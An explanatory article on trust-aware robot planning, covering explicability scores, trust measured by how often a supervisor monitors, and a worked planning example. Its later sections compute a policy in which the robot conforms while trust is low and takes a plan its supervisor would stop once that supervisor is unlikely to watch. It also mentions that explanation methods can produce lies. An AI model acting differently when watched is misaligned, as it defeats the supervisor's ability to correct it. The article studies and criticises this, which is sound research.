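# Trust dynamics and when robots may deviate from human expectations

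## The supervisor, the robot and the plan each has in mind

People who work with a robot form expectations of what it will do, and their trust in it rises or falls as they see how it behaves. Research on trust dynamics studies these changes over repeated work and their effects on how closely a person watches the robot, when the person steps in, and how much freedom the robot has in practice. Part of this research concerns robots that compute their own plans. Such a robot may find a more efficient way to do its task than the one people expect, and its designers have to decide when it may use it.

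This problem is studied in human-aware planning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine chooses its actions based on both the state of the world and what people believe about the machine. Much of the formal work comes from a group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book that collects the group's results, applies the same methods to software agents that have no body, so the term "robot" is used loosely in this field.

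In the simplest setting, a robot carries out a task, and a supervisor, the person responsible for that task, may watch the robot and may stop it. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) had participants supervise a robot with several errands on a grid map, including bringing coffee to a room. On the supervisor's map, the shortest route for the coffee is 12 units long, counting an ordinary step as one. The robot's map of the same floor includes that route but also a 6-unit route, which requires an action that the supervisor's map rules out. Participants were warned that the robot might sense or believe something they did not, and that it might be wrong. So a supervisor who sees the robot set off along the 6-unit route cannot tell from the route alone whether the robot has a better map or a faulty one.

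### Two models of one robot

Sreedharan and colleagues write a planning model as a list of five things, $\mathcal{M}=\langle F,A,I,G,C\rangle$. $F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false (the robot is in the corridor, the door is open), $A$ is the set of actions, $I$ the starting situation, $G$ the goal and $C$ the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. To roll through a doorway, the robot must be in the corridor and the door must be open; afterwards "in the room" is true and "in the corridor" is false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches it and the goal holds at the end. The cost of a valid plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an invalid plan has infinite cost.

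Two such models matter here. The robot's model, $\mathcal{M}^R$, is its own description of its actions, their costs, the starting situation and the goal. The human's model of the robot, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, is what the supervisor believes about those same things; the literature also calls it the mental model. The cheapest plan is the best plan according to the robot's model, and the expected plan is the best plan according to the human's model of the robot. (The usual technical terms are "optimal" and "explicable".)

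The two models can differ in any of their parts. In the coffee example, they differ in the map. In another example from Zahedi and Sreedharan, a rover on Mars has gained the ability to carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but the astronaut in charge still believes it must empty its store before each new sample. They agree about the terrain and the goal, but the astronaut's model of the sampling action includes an unnecessary precondition, so the astronaut expects a longer plan than the rover needs. People can also expect something the robot cannot do, in which case it cannot conform even if it is willing to. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter whose customers expect it to pass between two tables when it can only go round them.

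The mathematics depends on generous assumptions. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model is correct and that the robot has an accurate copy of the human's model. Kulkarni and colleagues also treat the human's model as an input, reasoning that developers usually have some generic picture of their users. Neither assumption is safe outside the laboratory. Assuming that the robot's model is correct is the more dangerous of the two, because a plan that is optimal under a wrong model may not work at all.

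### Four ways to bring the coffee

To choose between plans the robot needs a measure of how surprising each one would be. The usual measure is the explicability score, the negative of the distance between a plan $\pi$ and the expected plan $\pi^E$:

$$EX(\pi)=-\,\delta(\pi^E,\pi)$$

A score of zero means that the robot does exactly what the supervisor expects, and the score falls without limit as the robot's plan gets further from the expected one. If several plans are expected, Sreedharan and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest. The distance can be based on the actions in the two plans, but a common choice is the difference between their costs in the human's model.

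With that choice, the 12-unit coffee route scores 0, and the 6-unit route, which has infinite cost on the supervisor's map, scores minus infinity. Another errand in the same experiment, moving coffee from one room to another, gives a milder case. The supervisor's map has a route of cost 13, while the robot's cheapest route has a cost of 19 on both maps, so the robot's route scores $13-19=-6$. A supervisor would find this detour odd but possible. On the robot's map, the route the supervisor expects has a cost of 500, so insisting on it would be a bad choice. The score doesn't reflect this because it measures only how surprising a plan is, not how good it is.

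The robot can follow the plan the supervisor expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) requires that such a plan reach the goal in the robot's model and have the lowest or nearly the lowest possible cost in the human's model. The robot then delivers the coffee at a cost of 12, twice what its own map requires. Or it can follow its lowest-cost plan, at a cost of 6, without explaining it to the supervisor.

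The robot can also explain its plan. In this literature, an explanation is a set of corrections, $\varepsilon$, to the human's model, after which the robot's plan makes sense in the updated model $\mathcal{M}^R_h+\varepsilon$. Each correction concerns one item: a fact about the starting situation, part of the goal, or a precondition, effect or cost of some action. In the coffee example, the robot might tell the supervisor that a door marked as locked is open. If that correction makes the 6-unit route the best one on the supervisor's map as well, the supervisor now expects the lowest-cost plan. The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is a "minimally complete explanation".

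Explaining takes time and attention, so Zahedi and Sreedharan add its cost to that of the plan:

$$C_e(\langle\varepsilon,\pi\rangle)=C(\varepsilon)+C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R)$$

The short route with an explanation costs $6+C(\varepsilon)$, so it is better than the 12-unit route whenever the explanation costs less than 6. The plus sign in $\mathcal{M}^R_h+\varepsilon$ relies on the strong assumption that the supervisor hears, understands and believes the correction. The formula also doesn't require the correction to be true, and Sreedharan and colleagues show in a later chapter how the same formalism can generate lies.

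Between conforming and explaining there is room for compromise. Chakraborti and colleagues let the robot choose the plan and the explanation together, so as to minimise

$$|\varepsilon|+\alpha\,\bigl|\,C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R)-C^{*}\bigr|$$

where $|\varepsilon|$ is the number of corrections, $C^{*}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, and the designer sets the weight $\alpha$. The expected coffee route needs no corrections and costs 6 more than the cheapest, for a total of $6\alpha$. The short route with $n$ corrections totals $n$. So the robot explains if $\alpha$ exceeds $n/6$ and otherwise takes the long way round. A low $\alpha$ suits a robot in a collapsed building, or a rover on Mars, with little bandwidth to spare for talk. On a map with more routes the answer may lie in between: a couple of corrections, and a plan that is somewhat cheaper than the one the supervisor first had in mind.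 Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot that has just received a software update with new manoeuvres. It could reveal a few of them at a time and keep to its old habits for the rest, so as not to alarm its user.

Zahedi and Sreedharan use "balanced" more loosely, for a plan that may remain somewhat surprising even after the robot has explained itself. In their ordering, the perfectly expected plan (with an explanation, if one is needed) has the highest cost and is the least surprising. The lowest-cost plan, when left unexplained, is the most surprising, and the balanced plan falls between these two in both cost and surprise.

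### Trust, and what a supervisor does about it

Whether a robot following a surprising plan reaches the coffee depends on the supervisor. A designer has to separate several things here that people don't distinguish in everyday language.

Zahedi and Sreedharan take their definition of trust from *Not so different after all* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998), a review across several disciplines. It defines trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The definitions are similar, but the first treats trust as an intention and the second treats it as an attitude. Lee and See base this distinction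 on a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They reserve the word "reliance" for the behaviour.

Whether people rely on a machine depends on their workload, self-confidence and available time, as well as on how much they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, a supervisor busy with other work may let the coffee robot work without interfering, even if they don't trust it much. Anyone who infers trust from that behaviour will overestimate it.

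A supervisor's reliance on a robot consists of two decisions. The supervisor decides whether to monitor the robot as it carries out a given task, and whether to intervene by stopping it, typically after seeing something unexpected. Zahedi and Sreedharan say a supervisor accepts vulnerability in two ways, by choosing not to watch the robot or by choosing not to stop it when it does something odd. In their model, the level of trust determines how likely the supervisor is to watch. Trust and how strange the plan looks together determine how soon a watching supervisor intervenes. This model is simpler than Lee and See's account, which allows for all those other influences. It fits a point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person can reduce the risk of trusting by monitoring and constraining the other party, but perhaps only up to a threshold, beyond which more monitoring means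 less trust.

Trustworthiness, unlike all of these, is a property of the robot. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, make the contrast exact. They suppose that the supervisor has some standard for the task, which they call a contract, and is unsure which of several models describes the robot. Trust then grows with the chance that the supervisor gives to the contract's being met:

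$$P(\mathcal{C}^H)=\sum_{\mathcal{M}}P(\mathcal{C}^H\mid\mathcal{M})\,P(\mathcal{M})$$

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot always delivers the coffee and a 20 per cent chance that it delivers half the time. The supervisor then believes the chance of a delivery is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. The real chance may be 0.99 or 0.6, and it doesn't depend on what the supervisor believes. Trust is warranted only if it matches the real chance and is based on evidence of that chance.

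Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

### Markov decision processes

Planning a route settles what the robot does within one task. Over a series of tasks, the robot must also choose between kinds of plan, and each choice affects how the supervisor will treat the next task. Researchers model these choices with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a recurring choice under uncertainty. The process is always in one of a set of states, and in each state the decision-maker picks an action. The action has a cost and leads to a next state with transition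 probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. Later costs count for less, because a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cost once for every step of delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 12 at every step counts as 12 now, 10.8 at the next step and 9.72 at the one after, and the infinite sum is $12/(1-0.9)=120$. A cost of 6 at every step comes to 60. With $\gamma=0.5$ the totals shrink to 24 and 12, and the distant future hardly matters. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's version, the states are levels of the supervisor's trust and the actions are the kinds of plan the robot can follow. Because the state records only the current level of trust, the robot cannot distinguish a supervisor who has climbed to a middling level from one who has just fallen to it.

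### One delivery and many

In a single delivery between strangers, the supervisor has no record to go on, and *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023) notes that the conventional advice is to watch the robot the whole time. If the robot takes the 6-unit route, the supervisor sees it attempting something that seems impossible and stops it. The robot has then wasted its first few steps and also incurs any penalty for not delivering the coffee. If the supervisor steps in after three steps, any penalty above 9 makes the short route worse for the robot than the long one. Unless a brief explanation will do, the robot should take the route that the supervisor expects. This argument depends on the supervisor watching, because in Zahedi's analysis of the one-off case, an unwatched robot always turns to the plan that takes it less effort.

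Repetition changes the calculation on both sides. The expected route wastes 6 units on every delivery, or 600 over a hundred deliveries. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that earlier work on expected behaviour considered only a single interaction, and that over many interactions a one-time change to the surroundings may be better. In their restaurant example, two barriers would lead customers to expect the path that the robot has to take anyway.

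They also suggest that people are most surprised the first time they see an odd route, less surprised each time after that, and may eventually ignore it. Their model represents this with a discount factor on surprise, which does not distinguish between a customer who has learned why the robot goes round the tables and one who has stopped paying attention. The difference matters little for restaurant customers, but it matters more for a supervisor, who is there to notice when something is wrong. If a single task favours the expected plan, what changes when the same supervisor and robot work together many times?

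## Measuring trust by how often a person checks

After working with a robot repeatedly, a supervisor may come to trust it and no longer watch every task. During an unwatched task, the robot can take the 6-unit coffee route without being stopped. To plan for this, the robot has to predict how likely the supervisor is to watch, so its designers need a numerical measure of trust. One such measure is how often the supervisor checks on the robot.

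Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, make a general case for measuring trust this way. Game theorists often equate trust with cooperating in a game, which confuses trust with one of its results. Psychological definitions refer to inner states, such as a belief that the other party is benevolent, which outsiders can't observe directly. The paper instead defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, checking whether a partner cooperated takes time and effort. A trusting agent checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by a set threshold. After that it simply cooperates, and checks each round only with probability $p$. If a check reveals a defection, the agent goes back to checking every round. With $p=0.1$, a hundred rounds of established trust involve about ten checks, which an observer can count without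 knowing the agent's inner state.

Counting checks also makes sense for a supervised robot because a supervisor who isn't watching can't stop the robot when it does something wrong, however wary they say they are. Zahedi and Sreedharan therefore describe each trust level $i$ by a monitoring probability $\omega(i)$, the chance that a supervisor at that level watches a given task. They assume that $\omega(i)$ falls as trust rises and that only trust affects it. The second assumption keeps the planning problem small, but it is probably the weakest in the model.

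### From a questionnaire to ω(i)

Zahedi and Sreedharan take the trust level from a questionnaire and the monitoring probability from people's choices. After each round of supervising the robot, participants answered four questions from a scale by Bonnie Muir, who studied how people supervise automated systems. The questions cover the robot's predictability, its dependability, the person's faith in it and their overall trust. In the longer version of the scale printed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), the predictability item is about the system's behaviour from moment to moment, while the faith item is about whether it will cope with future situations. If a robot is about to do something its supervisor has never seen, the answer on faith may matter more than the other three, but the overall score does not show it separately.

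That score runs from 0 to 1, and cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 divide it into four trust levels. To estimate $\omega(i)$, Zahedi and Sreedharan started from a prior that treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updated it with the choices people made at that level. If people watched $m$ of $n$ tasks, the expected value under this prior is

$$\frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

so seven watched tasks out of ten would give $8/12$, or about 0.67. They left out participants whose robot had adapted its plans to their trust, so as not to bias the estimates in favour of their own method.

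| Trust level | Questionnaire score | ω(i) assumed before the data | ω(i) estimated in the 2023 paper | ω(i) estimated in the dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.721 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.638 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.523 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.233 | 0.282 |

The assumed values come from the Mars rover example, where Zahedi and Sreedharan set the monitoring probability to one minus a trust value for each level. This rule works well for the two upper levels. At the lowest level it predicts that the supervisor always watches, but people left more than a quarter of those tasks unwatched. The estimated chance of being watched falls by only about 0.2 from level 1 to level 3 and by another 0.29 at the last step, so most of the drop in monitoring comes at the top of the scale.

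The last column comes from Zahedi's dissertation, which looks more closely at the link between trust and monitoring. It uses 558 pairs of a trust score and a decision to watch or not, from 62 people who supervised a robot for ten rounds each. The correlation was −0.21 after the removal of five outliers. That is in the expected direction, but trust scores account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in whether people watched. (The reported degrees of freedom, 1,104, are about twice what 558 data points allow. The correlation would be statistically significant with the correct number too, though the test also treats repeated answers from one person as independent, which they are not.)

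Zahedi also fitted a model that doesn't cut trust into levels. It is a binomial regression, in which the probability of watching depends on the raw trust score $T$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{watch}\mid T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(kT+w)}}$$

Here $w$ sets the chance of watching at zero trust and $k$ sets how steeply that chance changes as trust rises. A negative $k$ means that people watch less as they trust more. Zahedi compared the two models on the 12 per cent of the data held back for testing. The four-level model had a log-likelihood of −43.4 and the regression had −44.6, where higher is better. The difference is small, and both models did only slightly better than one that gives even odds to every choice, which would get about −46.4 on about 67 test points. Knowing someone's trust score helped only a little in predicting whether they would watch.

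The four-level model has a practical advantage because a planner needs only four states. But the estimates are harder to interpret because participants at different trust levels supervised different errands, so the effect of trust can't be separated from any effect of the errand.

### Estimating trust between questionnaires

A robot can't give its supervisor a questionnaire after every delivery. It can, however, use the monitoring probabilities in reverse. Suppose a new supervisor is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 4. If they leave the first task unwatched, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of level 4 by

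$$\frac{1-0.233}{1-0.721}\approx 2.75$$

and its probability rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A second unwatched task brings it to 88 per cent. Neighbouring levels are harder to tell apart. Starting from even odds between levels 2 and 3, it would take eight unwatched tasks in a row to reach 90 per cent confidence in level 3, assuming that trust didn't change in the meantime.

The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, or OPTIMo, uses more evidence and lets trust change over time. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probability models with one for each moment. Trust is a hidden variable in each model, and its value depends partly on its value in the previous one. As Zahedi and Sreedharan describe it, the evidence includes whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether they reported that their trust had gone up, down or stayed the same, and any direct trust ratings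 they gave. A success makes higher trust more likely, and an intervention makes it less likely. The model outputs a probability for each possible value of trust, and a planner can use those probabilities when it can't observe trust directly, as in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018).

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, rely mainly on the robot's record of successes and failures. They represent trust after task $i$ by a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine its shape, and the predicted trust is its mean:

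$$\hat t_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\beta_i}$$

A success adds a fixed weight $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds a fixed weight $w^f$ to $\beta$. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set these weights to 20 and 50. Suppose a supervisor starts with $\alpha=60$ and $\beta=40$, so that trust is 0.60. After a success, trust rises to $80/120$, or 0.67. If the robot then fails, trust drops to $80/170$, or 0.47, and it takes five successes in a row to get back to 0.67.

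As the totals grow, each new event matters less. After a hundred tasks with ninety successes, the same supervisor would have $\alpha=1860$ and $\beta=540$, and trust would be 0.775. One more failure would lower it by less than 0.02, compared with almost 0.20 for the early failure. In the long run, trust in a robot with constant reliability $r$ settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s+(1-r)\,w^f}$$

With the same weights, this comes to about 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If trust should match reliability, people who weigh failures more heavily than successes end up trusting the robot too little. But the formula also implies that they would be slow to notice if a long-reliable robot got worse. Guo and Yang list their assumption of constant reliability as a limitation.

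To fit the model to a new person, Guo and Yang ask the person to report their trust after every task in a short training session and occasionally afterwards. The model combines these reports with typical weights and starting values estimated from earlier users' reports. They tested it on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Each person did 100 trials. With ten training trials and a trust report every ten trials after that, the model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. OPTIMo's was 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed the evidence it normally uses from people's interventions so that all the models would use only the robot's performance. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well OPTIMo does when it can use the supervisor's interventions.

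A bigger problem with the Beta model, for a robot that may depart from expectations, is that it counts a delivery as a success whether the robot took the expected route or one that looked impossible. Zahedi and Sreedharan criticise much of the earlier work on trust for treating performance as simply success or failure and ignoring what the supervisor expected. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) partly addresses this by updating the distribution at every timestep within a task, using a reward function that scores the robot's individual actions. With a suitable reward function, an odd turn in the corridor could lower the trust estimate before the robot delivers the coffee.

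### How trust rises and falls

Guo and Yang based their model on three patterns from earlier experiments. Trust at one moment depends strongly on trust just before it, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as people gain experience with the same machine.

Yang and colleagues compared how successes and failures affect trust. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 memory trials, each with a picture they had seen and one they had not. Participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

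Correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points, so one failure cancelled out roughly three successes. These changes didn't differ significantly in size between the three groups, but a less reliable aid failed more often, and the losses added up. By the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aid was 70, 80 and 90 per cent reliable. All three figures are below the aid's reliability, as the Beta model would predict for people who give failures more weight.

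Some of the variation had little to do with the aid's competence. When people had first chosen correctly and then received bad advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A supervisor with this bias will partly forgive a robot for a harmless fault, although the next fault of the same kind may do a lot of harm. People also gave the aid more credit for correct advice when their own first answer had been wrong.

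*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found a similar pattern in automated driving. Trust fell sharply once participants saw that the automation was imperfect, then rose again over several intersections if no further problems occurred.

Newer experiments with physical robots show how much the first failure matters. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot made a deliberate mistake by freezing while holding a piece, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust fell from 6.66 after the first, faultless puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures changed it little. Participants rated their trust only after the first puzzle and the puzzles with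 failures, so the study can't show how much trust recovered between failures.

People also trusted the robot more after a misplaced or dropped piece if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on as though nothing had happened. A vague apology worked about as well as an accurate explanation followed by a repair; the difference was not significant.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar effect of apologies. In a task where a robot delivered materials, a failure lowered trust by 19.5 points to 57.0. An apology with a sad face raised it to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In another task, trust fell by 20.1 points and the apology restored 38 per cent of the loss. An apology gives no direct evidence that the robot is less likely to fail next time, so a recovery in trust after an apology doesn't show that people have found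 the robot reliable.

### When checking and trust come apart

These experiments measured how much trust people reported, but a planner that uses $\omega(i)$ has to predict what they will do. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found a low average correlation across people. Those who trusted a system more did not necessarily depend on it more.

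Workload is one reason. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US military aviators who handled four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Their trust ratings didn't predict how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over tasks that needed constant adjustment, such as tracking a target, and more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but it did detect effects of workload and task type, and $\omega(i)$ doesn't account for either.

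How often a person checks also depends on the stakes, as Zahedi and Sreedharan's scoring system shows. Their participants could watch the robot or label images for an extra 100 points. A successful task earned 100 points, a failed one lost 200, and stopping a robot that was going wrong earned 50. If the robot would fail with probability $q$, someone who labels images can expect $200-300q$ points, and someone who watches and stops every failing robot can expect $100-50q$. Watching therefore earns more on average only if the robot would fail more than 40 per cent of the time. If a failure lost 1,000 points, that threshold would drop to about 10 per cent, so a supervisor could have reason to start watching without changing their opinion of the robot. The instructions also told participants that their main responsibility was to make sure the robot completed its task, which may have led them to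 watch more than the points alone would justify. A designer therefore can't apply the values of $\omega(i)$ from that game to a hospital or a warehouse.

Surveys of people who use AI software give similar results, though they measure checking less directly. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, whether they generally trusted the answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. About two thirds said that they double-checked, so for many, checking may be a habit. The survey used one question for each concept and relied on people's own reports. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This result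 is compatible with a weak link like the one in Zahedi's data.

In interviews with students, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that they relied heavily on AI systems despite having little trust in them. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The students thought the experts knew more, but social barriers kept them from asking. Someone who inferred trust from the students' behaviour would have concluded that they trusted the AI more.

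People also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. Most adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, but the trust of "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. A monitoring probability of 0.5 could describe a group in which everyone watches half the time, or one in which half the people always watch and the rest never do. A robot that planned with the average would be wrong about everyone in the second group.

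The correlation of −0.21 has a related problem, because it combines differences between people with changes in each person over time. If trusting people watch less because they are easy-going, a robot can't get a cautious supervisor to watch less by earning their trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan's approach depends on changes within a person, so a designer would have to record when each supervisor watches, along with the workload and stakes at the time, and see whether that supervisor checks less as their trust rises. This record would also give a direct estimate of how likely the supervisor is to watch the next task.

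## Planning over many tasks: when to switch from the expected plan to the cheapest

Once a robot has estimated how likely its supervisor is to watch, it can plan for later tasks as well as the present one. Zahedi and Sreedharan do this with a two-layer planner. The lower layer finds the expected, balanced and cheapest plans for each task. The upper layer is the Markov decision process over trust levels, in which each step is a whole task. Its policy assigns one of the three plans to each trust level.

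To compute that policy, the upper layer needs each plan's effect on trust and its average cost, since the robot can't predict whether the supervisor will watch.

### How a plan changes trust

The expected plan always raises trust by one level, unless trust is already at the top. If the robot follows any other plan $\pi$ at trust level $i$, trust can rise, stay the same or fall, with these probabilities:

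$$\Pr(i\to i+1)=1-\omega(i)$$

$$\Pr(i\to i)=\omega(i)\,\mathcal{P}(EX(\pi))$$

$$\Pr(i\to i-1)=\omega(i)\,\bigl(1-\mathcal{P}(EX(\pi))\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ converts the explicability score into the chance that a watching supervisor keeps their present level of trust. That chance is higher for less surprising plans. For example, if a designer chose $\mathcal{P}=e^{EX/10}$, a detour with a score of −6 would leave trust unchanged 55 per cent of the time, and a route that looked impossible would always lower it. Trust can't rise above the top level, so the first two probabilities add up to the chance of staying there.

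In the first equation, an unwatched task raises trust whatever the robot did. Zahedi and Sreedharan reason that the supervisor finds the goal achieved without having had to watch. But a supervisor who comes back to find the coffee in the room doesn't know which route the robot took, so a route they would have stopped raises trust as much as one they would have approved. With the monitoring probabilities that Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated from people's choices, a robot that always took the cheapest plan would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going from the lowest trust level to the highest in three tasks ($0.279\times0.362\times0.477$).

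The equations penalize small deviations much more heavily when the supervisor sees them. When the supervisor is watching, a plan with even one unexpected step can at best leave trust unchanged, while a fully expected plan is certain to raise it.

### What a plan costs on average

The expected cost of a plan depends on the chance that the supervisor watches:

$$C(i,\pi)=(1-\omega(i))\,C_e(\pi)+\omega(i)\,C_{\text{seen}}(\pi)$$

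$C_e$ is the cost of carrying out the whole plan, including any explanation. For the expected plan, $C_{\text{seen}}$ equals $C_e$, because the supervisor has no reason to step in. For the other plans, $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the cost of the steps taken before the supervisor stops the robot, plus a penalty for not reaching the goal. The planner assumes that a watching supervisor will eventually stop any plan that isn't fully expected, and that the robot knows when. Neither term includes the value of the supervisor's time.

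### A worked example

Suppose the coffee robot makes the same delivery repeatedly. The expected route costs 12. The short route costs 6 if nobody watches, and 20 if the supervisor sees it and stops the robot (3 for the steps already taken and 17 for the missing coffee). Each deviation the supervisor sees lowers trust by one level, unless trust is already at level 1, the lowest. The discount factor is 0.9.

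In a single task, the short route costs on average

$$6\,(1-\omega(i))+20\,\omega(i)=6+14\,\omega(i)$$

Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected discounted cost of all deliveries from now on, starting at level $i$. It is the smaller of two quantities, one for each route:

$$V_i=\min\Bigl\{\,12+0.9\,V_{i+1},\;\; 6+14\,\omega(i)+0.9\bigl[(1-\omega(i))\,V_{i+1}+\omega(i)\,V_{i-1}\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

At the ends of the scale, $V_5$ means $V_4$ and $V_0$ means $V_1$. The best policy is to take the expected route at levels 1, 2 and 3 and the short route at level 4. Its costs follow from two equations:

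$$V_4=9.262+0.9\,(0.767\,V_4+0.233\,V_3),\qquad V_3=12+0.9\,V_4$$

These give $V_4\approx97.4$ and $V_3\approx99.6$. Each lower level adds one more expected delivery at the start.

| Trust level | ω(i) | Average cost of the short route in one task | Break-even ω | Best plan | Discounted cost from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 16.1 | 0.383 | expected | 103.5 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 14.9 | 0.343 | expected | 101.7 |
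| 3 | 0.523 | 13.3 | 0.336 | expected | 99.6 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 9.3 | 0.429 | cheapest | 97.4 |

A robot that always took the expected route would incur a cost of 120 from any starting level, and one that always took the short route would incur about 148 starting from level 1. The best policy's cost is 14 per cent lower than that of always taking the expected route if the robot starts at the lowest level, and 19 per cent lower if it starts at the highest.

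The break-even column shows the monitoring probability at which the two routes would be equally good, if $\omega$ changed at that level alone. For levels 1 to 3 it is

$$\omega^{*}(i)=\frac{6}{14+0.9\,(V_{i-1}-V_{i+1})}$$

The 6 in the numerator is what the short route saves when nobody is watching. In the denominator, 14 is the difference in cost between a stopped and an unwatched delivery, and the rest is the cost of having less trust afterwards. At level 3 this gives $6/17.87$, or 0.336. Level 4 needs a different calculation because $V_4$ depends on $\omega(4)$. At the break-even point, the short route saves nothing on average even at the top level, so every level costs 120 and losing trust adds no cost. The denominator is then 14, which gives $6/14$, or 0.429.

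If the robot considers only the present task, the threshold is 0.429 at every level. The estimated monitoring probabilities are all above it at levels 1 to 3 and well below it at level 4, so a robot that accounted for the chance of being watched but ignored future trust would follow exactly the same policy. Planning ahead changes the policy only when $\omega$ lies between the two thresholds. If the supervisor watched 40 per cent of tasks at level 3, the short route would cost 11.6 on average, and a robot that ignored future trust would take it. The trust-aware robot would follow the expected plan for one more delivery to reach level 4. With a discount factor below about 0.3, it too would take the short route. Zahedi and Sreedharan point out that designers can use the discount factor to control how hard the robot pursues trust.

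Losing trust does little to deter the robot in this example. If a single seen deviation dropped the supervisor from level 4 to level 1, the robot would have to make three expected deliveries before it could take the short route again, but $V_4$ would rise only to about 102.5, still far below 120. While it rebuilds trust, the robot does what a robot that always conforms would do anyway. At level 4, the robot would keep to the expected route only if the cost of being stopped were above about 31.8, instead of 20.

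The averages also don't show how many deliveries are missed. In the long run, out of every hundred attempted deliveries, the robot takes the short route unwatched about 62 times, the supervisor stops it 19 times, and it takes the expected route the other 19 times to regain trust. The average cost per delivery is 9.8 instead of 12, but nearly a fifth of the coffee doesn't arrive, whereas a robot that always took the expected route would deliver all of it. The policy is an improvement only if 20 is a reasonable penalty for a missed delivery.

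A balanced plan wouldn't help here, because it gives up part of the saving and the supervisor still stops it. If it cost 9 when unwatched and 20 when stopped, it would be worse than the expected route at the three lower levels. It would also be worse than the short route at level 4, even if it never lowered trust.

### The rover and the parameter tests

Zahedi and Sreedharan demonstrated the planner on the Mars rover whose new storage abilities the astronaut doesn't know about. In the first of four sample tasks, the rover has to send data on metal samples from two places. With the monitoring probabilities that Zahedi and Sreedharan assumed before collecting any data, the best policy was again to use the expected plan at the first three levels and the cheapest plan at the fourth, as in the coffee example.

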